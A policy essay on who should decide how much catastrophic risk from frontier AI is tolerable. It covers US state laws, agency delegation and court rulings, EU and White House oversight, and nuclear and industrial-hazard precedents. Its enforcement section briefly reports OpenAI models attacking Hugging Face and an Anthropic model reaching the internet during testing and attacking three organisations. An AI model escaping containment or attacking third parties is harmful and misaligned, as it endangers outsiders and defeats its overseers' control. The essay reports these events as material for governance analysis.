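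Legislatures are slow, and delay is riskier than usual with AI. Sponsors introduced the RAISE bill in March 2025, and both houses passed it in June. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that it reached the governor only in December. It takes effect 21 months after its introduction. In that time, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, and OpenAI first promised safeguards for "Critical" models and then released such a model. Illinois lawmakers delayed the start of their audits from 2027 to 2028, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Rewind 93.5). In September 2026, Amodei described a danger of AI agents taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be before the first audit.

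The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53's approach despite these problems. It argues that acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and on public bodies to check their claims. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step, and think California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

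This is a persuasive case against writing detailed technical tests into a statute in 2025. California sends its reports to an emergency-services office, and legislators have few staff who could tell a good test for dangerous capabilities from a bad one. But legislators don't need such staff to decide that a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of mass casualties is too high, and they could have left measuring the risk to others.

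More evidence also won't produce a limit unless somebody has the job of proposing one. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the law's definitions of which models and companies it covers. From 2028, the annual report of New York's new office must include any changes to the act that the office recommends, so it could ask the legislature to adopt a maximum risk. The Illinois emergency agency gets the same task a year later.

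## Leaving the level to a regulatory agency

New York's new office can recommend a maximum risk, but it can't impose one. In many older industries, the legislature has given an agency that power and a phrase to guide it. The US Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what is adequate. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must regulate chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk". California's SB 1047 used the same phrase but left the courts to define it case by case. An agency can define it in advance for every company, which would have addressed much of Governor Hochul's complaint that New York's bill was too vague.

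### How a phrase becomes a level

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits for common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. The EPA reviews the medical evidence, proposes a limit, explains its reasons and invites comments from anyone. It must answer the important comments before it issues the final rule, which opponents can then challenge in court. In 1997 the EPA limited fine soot to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. After studies found harm at lower concentrations, it lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, without Congress having to amend the Act.

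Congress has sometimes fixed the level itself, with odd results. Under a 1960 law, regulators can't approve any colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals, so the tolerance is zero. By the 1980s scientists could estimate very small risks, and the Food and Drug Administration approved a dye whose lifetime cancer risk it put at no more than one in 19 billion. If all 240 million Americans had used the dye for life, the expected number of extra cancers would have been

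$$\frac{240\text{ million}}{19{,}000\text{ million}} \approx 0.013$$

or roughly a one-in-80 chance of a single case. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the statute left the agency no choice, and overturned the approval.

Numbers in AI statutes could go out of date much faster. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model. An agency could lower the threshold without waiting for a majority of legislators to agree.

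But a computing threshold is only a proxy for danger. If legislators decide that the public should bear at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe, better tests two years later don't make that decision wrong. The need for revision is therefore a strong reason to let an agency choose the tests and capability thresholds, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much risk to tolerate. The dye is a partial exception, because zero tolerance seemed sensible only until scientists could measure the risks it ruled out.

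An agency can also hire specialists and apply one standard to every developer, whereas developers' own thresholds differ. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. The government lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and the developers' talent, though she thinks it could acquire them.

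The main objection is that unelected officials make a value choice. The EPA's scientists can estimate how many more people would die at 12 micrograms than at 9, but that estimate doesn't determine how many deaths are too many. In November 2025, after a change of president, the EPA asked a court to throw out the 9-microgram limit it had adopted the year before, although the statutory phrase was the same. Vague phrases also let legislators vote for "adequate protection", which nobody opposes, and later blame the agency for the number it chose.

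Khan raises a related problem with the "adaptive" institutions that OpenAI wants for AI. An agency that keeps updating its own standards has a lot of discretion, and the most technically capable party, usually a developer, can keep trying to influence it. She proposes the ordinary US procedure for binding rules, with public comments and a reasoned basis for each change. That makes the agency slower and reduces its advantage over a statute, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile for a limit that shouldn't change often anyway.

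### What US courts would allow

If Congress ordered a new agency to block the release of any AI model that poses an "unacceptable risk" and gave no further guidance, companies would probably argue that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the agency. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that delegates a decision to an agency must give it an "intelligible principle" to follow.

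In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), business groups and several states made this argument against the Clean Air Act, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. The justices read "requisite" to mean neither more nor less strict than necessary, and noted that they had never required a statute to contain a definite criterion for how much harm is too much. They also held that the EPA could not consider compliance costs when it set the limits, so Congress had settled one large value question even with this loose wording.

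The Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies whatever is "sufficient" to subsidise phone and internet services for groups such as poor and rural customers. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount. The Court voted six to three not to require a numerical cap, because the statute made clear whom the FCC should help and with what kinds of service. It also allowed the FCC to rely on a private company's calculations, because the FCC made the final decisions.

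The imagined AI statute would probably survive too, as the Court has not struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935. But "unacceptable risk" gives less guidance than the phrases in either case, because it doesn't specify which harms count, who has to find them unacceptable or whether a model's benefits can outweigh them. Under *Whitman*, Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader powers, and an agency can't make up for missing guidance by adopting a narrow standard of its own. Congress could remove most of the legal danger with a few sentences that name the harms and specify whether benefits count, without setting a numerical limit.

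*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) limits the powers an agency can claim from a general phrase in a statute. The EPA had tried to reduce carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar, relying on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held, again by six to three, that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political significance, a rule known as the *major questions doctrine*. An agency that blocked one dangerous model would have that authorisation, because the imagined statute expressly provides for blocking. The agency probably would not be authorised to impose an industry-wide cap on computing power or a ban on using AI to improve AI, even if either would reduce the risk more.

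*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide the best reading themselves. An agency can still set the tolerance if the statute gives it that discretion, which the Court recognised some statutes do deliberately, often through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its boundaries and reasoned properly. "Unacceptable" looks like one of these words, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding "as determined by the agency". Judges would still decide what counts as a "release", and therefore whether the agency could stop a company from using a model internally. The agency would also need good evidence. In the Benzene case of 1980, the Court threw out a limit because the regulator had not shown that the risk was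 significant.

### Who controls the agency

Majone's case for delegation rested on his assumption that officials would not depend on the next election. Congress used to secure this independence by creating commissions of experts who served staggered terms and whom the president could not fire without cause (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026). The limit on firing relied on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. President Trump tested that precedent by firing two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, over policy disagreements.

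On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court sided with the president by six votes to three and overruled the precedent. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the Court held that Congress can't protect agency heads from dismissal if their agencies exercise executive power. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that, in a separate case, the Court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official. Majone used examples like central banks, but an agency that blocks products looks much more like the FTC.

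A president who disagreed with the AI agency about what risk is "unacceptable" could therefore replace its leaders. This power makes the agency more accountable to an elected politician, which partly answers the democratic objection, but it also makes the risk level less stable. The law firm Weil notes that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC, so the practical effect depends on how future presidents behave. A level set in a formal rule would have some protection, since new leaders would need notice and comment to change it. If the agency decided model by model, new leaders could relax the level with the next release.

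### Who sets the level in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". It presumes that a model has such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks among the main dangers. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

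The EU's code of practice hands that question to the provider:

1. The provider defines tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which risks it will accept and with what safety margin.
2. It tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable by those criteria.
3. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
4. It sends its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

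Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance with the Act another way.

The AI Office has much stronger powers than any US state. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a developer with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

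So the provider sets the level, and the AI Office decides whether to challenge it. If a provider's criteria accepted a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, no figure in the Act or the code would make that a breach. The AI Office would have to argue that the company had not mitigated the risk enough, and the EU's courts could review its decision. Other providers would probably learn more about the real limit from the first such case than from the code.

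### Enforcement since August 2026

No such case exists yet. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties to manage that risk. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says companies generally have until August 2027 to bring their oldest models into compliance.

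The first real test involves the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a similar episode in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, 高 reports. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

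By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them. If it does not, the AI Office can police the risk from models on the market but not the risk from developing them.

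Staffing limits the AI Office too. Just over 40 of its more than 140 employees work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to assess the work of several of the world's richest companies, each of which knows its own models far better. Four months is also a short time to judge a regulator.

### The US executive's route

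In May 2026, without a new statute, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had already renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A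 May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The NSA director's decision sets a capability threshold for review, not an acceptable level of risk. The order doesn't specify what result should stop a release, and it doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. It also rules out using the framework as a mandatory licence.

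In practice, the government has restricted releases anyway. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

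Officials therefore decided how much risk was too much in at least one case, without statutory language to interpret or a published rule to apply. They may well have been right about those models. But the president can call the arrangement voluntary one month and use it to hold back a product the next. The administration told companies that it would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

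In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Since the *Slaughter* ruling, he can dismiss the chairman at will. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump has defended self-policing by arguing that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That argument is hard to reconcile with the government's own testing programme.

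OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a stronger federal evaluator. Khan explains that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Only Anthropic's plan would let the government enforce its view of acceptable risk against an unwilling company, and Congress would still have to define the acceptable level, in words or as a number.

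### What secrecy does to accountability

Forlini reported on 4 August that the administration had finished its framework by 1 August and shown it to selected companies, but had no plans to publish it. Conner found that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the government can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

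Suppose the secret threshold for concern is breaking into five of ten test networks. A new model breaks into six, and after meeting with its developer, the officials let the release go ahead. They may have found the safeguards convincing, raised the threshold to seven or given in to pressure. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't hold the officials to the level they had set. The executive order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a worried citizen has no obvious case to bring to court.

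Congress has the same difficulty. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the controls on Anthropic. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust, and the group described the framework as the only federal check on models before deployment. Congress can't sensibly decide whether to replace that check without seeing how it works.

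Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't design a model to stay below it or argue that it is in the wrong place. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, although Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August.

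Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. But the government could keep the test material classified and still publish which harms it tests for, what result leads it to object and who decides. The coalition asked for something similar, the "parameters of the process" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

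Europe's law is public, but regulators apply some of it in private. Providers give the AI Office their full frameworks, but the code doesn't require them to publish more than a summary. The AI Office also held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies before its powers took effect. Outsiders get some view of the process through an advisory forum with a civil-society co-chair, which received an update on enforcement in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But if the AI Office accepts a provider's criteria in a private dialogue, Europeans won't know what level of risk it has accepted for them.

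## Who fixed tolerable risk in nuclear power and major industrial hazards

Regulators of nuclear power stations and chemical plants in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands published the levels of risk they tolerate, unlike the White House, which has not published its AI criteria. The regulators did so only after many of the plants were running. American commissioners, British inspectors and Dutch ministers chose the levels, and only the Dutch made theirs legally binding.

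### United States: words from Congress, numbers from the regulator

Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear power in 1954 but left the regulator to work out what that meant, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. For the next two decades, the regulator's engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required strong containment buildings and distance from towns. If a plant met these requirements, they concluded that it posed no undue risk. They did not calculate how much risk remained, because there was no good method until 1975.

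The method breaks an accident into steps. Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, the backup cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment then fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of a large release by this route is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Once analysts could add up thousands of such routes, people could ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the job, what total it would accept.

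In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within weeks, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of technical experts that Congress had established to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended numerical safety goals. A presidential commission later told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. The committee wrote the first draft of the goals in 1980, although the NRC's history describes choosing such criteria as a "predominantly social and political" task.

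The committee made many value judgements in its draft. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause at most ten delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. It also wanted a large accident to count for more than many small ones that killed the same number of people in total. Under its formula, an accident that killed *N* people at once counted as $N^{1.2}$ deaths, so one that killed 1,000 people counted as almost 4,000.

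The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade group, proposed that a plant should add at most one in 100,000 to the yearly risk of death for the most exposed person nearby. It opposed using risk calculations as a licensing condition for individual plants. Chauncey Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, wanted to rely heavily on companies' financial interest in protecting their own reactors. He recognised that this interest has a gap. A containment building protects the neighbours but not the reactor, so the regulator would have to require safeguards of that kind. AI companies' commercial interest in safety has a similar gap.

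The NRC held two workshops in 1981, with participants from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a proposal for comment in 1982. In 1983 it adopted revised goals for a two-year trial, during which nobody could use them in licensing or argue about them in the NRC's hearings. Staff compared the goals with a few of the NRC's earlier decisions and found that the two were generally consistent, although the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties.

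The commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted the final version in August 1986. It has two goals in words. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The advisory committee had split over whether to delete "comparable to". Two numerical objectives support these goals:

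- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Later guidance translates this into one in two million a year.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, or about one in 500,000 a year.

The NRC justified 0.1% by saying it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it. That is a judgement about other people's feelings, and scientific evidence could not have settled the choice between 0.1% and 0.5%. The commissioners added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

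Their choice of whom to average over mattered too. The draft had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have allowed a high risk near the plant if enough people lived far away. The final version reduced the distance to ten miles. But neither objective limits the total number of deaths. A plant that just meets the cancer objective would be expected to cause one death every ten years if 50,000 people live within ten miles, and one every year if 500,000 do.

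The objectives also cover only deaths. Unlike the definitions of catastrophe in US state laws on AI, they leave out contaminated land and other economic losses. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC considered widening its treatment of such losses, but in 2013 it decided only to update its cost-benefit guidance.

### What a policy statement does

The NRC issued its goals as a policy statement, which announces how an agency intends to use its discretion but, unlike a regulation, does not bind companies. A plant's estimated risk can be one factor in a licensing decision, but the NRC said the goals could not be the sole basis for one. A company that follows the regulations is presumed to provide adequate protection. In 1990 the commissioners saw no need to define "adequate protection" or tie it formally to the goals.

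The goals mainly help the NRC to judge its own rules. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a staff paper, notes that the policy statement was not a regulation but influenced decisions on *backfits*, which are changes the NRC orders at existing plants. If a backfit goes beyond what adequate protection requires, the NRC can order it only if it substantially improves safety and justifies its cost. Staff screen these proposals against targets derived from the goals, so a change that barely reduces an already low risk is unlikely to go ahead. The goals therefore also limit what the NRC can ask of companies.

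One of those targets is that severe damage to a reactor core should occur no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. If 100 reactors ran at exactly that level, the country should expect one such accident a century. The commissioners called this figure a "useful subsidiary benchmark" and explicitly refused to impose it as a requirement, although Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, present it as something US operators must show they meet.

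This form is justifiable because the estimates are very uncertain, and a binding limit would have encouraged companies and opponents to fight over each assumption behind them. The disadvantage is that the public has no right to the level of safety the NRC aims for, so someone who lives near a plant can't demand its closure just because its estimated risk exceeds the published figure.

In March 2026, the NRC published a new licensing rule that Congress had ordered in 2019. The rule gives applicants more influence over which measure of risk they use. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC accepts. In its reply to public comments, NRC (2026) confirmed that the 1986 objectives are one acceptable choice and that applicants can propose others.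 The NRC rejected one commenter's request to put human health above efficiency by writing the objectives into the rule, and another's request to set a number for acceptable risk.

AI developers also propose their own criteria under the EU's code of practice, but a reactor company needs the NRC's approval before it can build or operate.

### The 2025 presidential order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider how cautious it should be. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he blamed the NRC for trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. The order requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months and to make final decisions on new reactors within 18 months of an application.

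The order does not set a new maximum risk. Instead, it changes what the NRC must consider when it judges safety:

- The NRC must weigh the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security alongside safety and health.
- It must reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm, along with the rule that companies keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which rests on that assumption.
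- It must adopt thresholds that focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".
- It must shrink its advisory committee to the legal minimum and restrict the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

Trump had some support from Congress for this. A 2024 statute told the NRC to regulate in a way that does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. It is also reasonable to count the harm from the coal or gas that people burn when a reactor isn't built, as the advisory committee did in 1980. But Congress has kept the words "adequate protection" throughout, and a president can apparently push the regulator to interpret them very differently.

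The NRC's independence offers limited protection against this pressure. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Slaughter* probably makes such dismissals lawful.

The revision has been slower than the order demanded. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly its most consequential in a generation. On 22 October, a month before the final deadline, the NRC announced the first major change to its reactor regulations that it had completed under the order. That rule lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still meet all the NRC's safety requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

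Three weeks later the NRC announced a rule to narrow its advisory committee's reviews. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change. Still, the committee, which first pressed the NRC to state its risk tolerance, will review fewer of the agency's decisions.

### Britain: how an inspectorate came to state the figures

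In the 1970s about 30,000 people lived on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, beside large stores of oil and liquefied gas. Residents campaigned against companies' plans to build refineries there too. Ministers asked for an investigation of the whole area, and HSE published *Canvey* in 1978. Its investigators estimated how likely fires, explosions and toxic clouds were to kill residents, and recommended improvements. HSE did not think the existing plants had to close. A second report in 1981 gave lower estimates, partly because companies had made changes and partly because the calculations had improved.

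HSE could estimate the risk at Canvey, but no statute specified how much risk was too much. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In practice, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a new valve would prevent harm worth £100,000, the company would probably have to fit it for £150,000, but not for £5 million. This test determines when a company can stop spending on safety, but not whether the remaining risk is low enough for the plant to run at all.

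The question became harder to avoid when the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board applied to build a nuclear power station, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. A public inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. Objectors could present evidence and question the board's witnesses. According to ONR, the present nuclear regulator, Layfield found that the board's design criteria differed from the principles nuclear inspectors used to judge its plans. He asked for the avoidable inconsistencies to be removed.

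He also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations. HSE began the resulting document by quoting a passage in which he wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" and that the public had too little information.

The government approved Sizewell B in March 1987, before HSE had written the guidelines. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* on 4 February 1988, with comments due by 6 May. A minister told the House of Lords that it was "a contribution to public discussion" (Hansard, Parliament's official record, 1988). The Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE on which employers and trade unions were represented, would form its own view after reading the comments (Hansard, 1988). Twenty-four organisations and individuals replied (written answer,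 Hansard, 1988). The commission sent its response to ministers in July.

HSE's framework, including its 1992 revision, has three main figures for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public:

| Yearly risk of death | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that anyone living near a large industrial plant should have to tolerate |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for a new nuclear power station |
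| 1 in 1,000,000 | A level so low that most people would not change their behaviour to avoid it |

Between the top and bottom of this range, a company may operate but must still make every reasonably practicable improvement.

HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. Workers in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as some miners, faced about a one-in-1,000 chance of being killed each year, and HSE took this as the most that workers in general should tolerate. It set the limit for the public at one in 10,000, close to the average risk of dying on the roads. But miners are paid for the danger and drivers benefit from driving, while the neighbours of a power station may get nothing in return. Shrader-Frechette's point about consent applies here, since tolerating one risk doesn't oblige a person to accept another of the same size.

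HSE extended the approach to workplace hazards in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), after publishing a draft for comment in 1999. It added that a site should have no more than a one-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills at least 50 people. HSE based this limit on what society had been prepared to tolerate at Canvey, so the risk tolerated in practice at one site, where many residents had objected, became a guide for others.

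Parliament had chosen the words "reasonably practicable", and its members asked questions about the figures but never voted on them. The public had a long inquiry and two opportunities to comment, which is more than anyone outside an AI company gets before the company publishes a safety framework. But Layfield had hoped that public opinion would underlie the judgement, and two dozen replies fall well short of that. HSE was also free to disagree with all of them.

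### The Netherlands: a number that went to parliament

The Netherlands is densely populated, and many of its chemical plants and gas storage sites are close to homes. In the 1980s its environment ministry proposed numerical limits on risk so that planners could decide how far homes should be from these sites. Ministers put the limits to parliament in a series of policy papers, including *Omgaan met risico's* ("Dealing with Risks") in 1989.

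The main limit for new developments is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. It applies to a place, and assumes that someone stays there all year without protection. Suppose a tank 300 metres from a field has a one-in-100,000 chance of rupturing each year, and a rupture would kill one in ten people standing in the field. The risk there is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

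which is exactly at the limit. Officials can join all such points into a line on a map and keep new houses, schools and hospitals outside it.

The ministry explained that it had based the number on the death rate of children aged 10 to 14, which was the lowest of any age group at about one in 10,000 a year. It decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to that rate. Someone could easily have argued for 0.1% or 5%, but ministers stated the choice in a form that a member of parliament could understand and oppose without being able to model a gas explosion.

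The policy papers guided planners for years but did not always bind them. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede and killed 23 people. The government made the one-in-a-million limit legally binding in a 2004 decree on the external safety of hazardous establishments. Local authorities could no longer approve new homes inside the line or permit a plant whose line would enclose existing ones. They had several years to deal with homes that were already too close, for instance by getting the company to reduce the danger or by moving residents. The government kept the limit when a new environmental law replaced the decree in 2024.

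Ministers treated large accidents more flexibly. Their guideline for the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least *N* people was

$$F(N) \le \frac{10^{-3}}{N^2}$$

for ten or more deaths. Multiplying the number of deaths by ten therefore reduces the permitted frequency a hundredfold. Under the 2004 decree, a local authority could exceed this guideline, but it had to explain why. Elected councils thus kept some control over the trade-off between the danger and the benefits of a site, while nobody could trade away the basic protection for an individual home.

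For an accident that kills at least 50 people, the Dutch formula gives one in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. Actual safety probably differs much less, because HSE's figure marks the edge of what is intolerable and British companies must reduce risk further wherever reasonably practicable. But the two countries are rich neighbours with similar industries and access to the same science, so a gap this large between their figures is hard to explain without a difference in values or in the purpose each intended for its number.

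The Dutch case comes closest to a political choice of a number because ministers proposed it openly, members of parliament could challenge it before it became binding, and the government then put it into law. Specialists still had a great deal of influence because they suggested the measure and estimated the risks, and a change in their assumptions can move the line by hundreds of metres. The government partly dealt with this by prescribing the calculation software and method, so a company can't choose the model that gives it the lowest figure.

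### What AI lacks

| | United States (nuclear) | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the figures | NRC commissioners, after a draft by their expert committee | HSE, at the request of a public inquiry | Ministers, after putting them to parliament |
| How outsiders could object | Workshops and written comments | Written comments, after a long inquiry | Through members of parliament |
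| What happens if a site misses the figure | The NRC may consider it with other evidence | Inspectors normally treat the risk as intolerable | The authority must refuse the permit or the new homes |

Behrens and Özcan conclude from nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines that government agencies usually define how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove they stay within that limit. The histories support this general pattern, but AI lacks three things that made it workable.

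Nuclear regulators had more useful data than is available for AI. They had seen very few meltdowns, but pumps, valves and pipes fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability. An AI model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, so analysts can't multiply those rates to estimate the chance of a catastrophe with much confidence. Much of the danger from AI also comes from deliberate misuse. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk, and promised only to keep it very low. An AI risk tolerance with the same exception would leave out much of the danger from biological weapons and cyberattacks.

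A power station also has a fixed site, so officials can mark out a zone around it, and the people living in that zone have a reason to organise, as Canvey's residents did. Moving a school further away would not protect it from an AI model, and most of the people at risk have no local council or planning inquiry where they can object.

Finally, no licensing agency in the United States or Europe has to approve every AI release. Legislatures could create one without waiting for better data. According to the Federal Register text, the United States authorised the construction of 133 reactors that have since been completed between 1954 and 1978, before the NRC had any numerical safety goal. The regulator could refuse a licence based on two words from Congress and its engineers' judgement.

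But those engineers could make up for some of their ignorance with thick concrete and distance, which help even when nobody knows how likely an accident is. AI developers have less reliable barriers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An AI licensing agency that started with a standard stated only in words would therefore need to be more willing to refuse licenses than the early nuclear regulators were.

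## Who fixed the failure rates allowed in aviation

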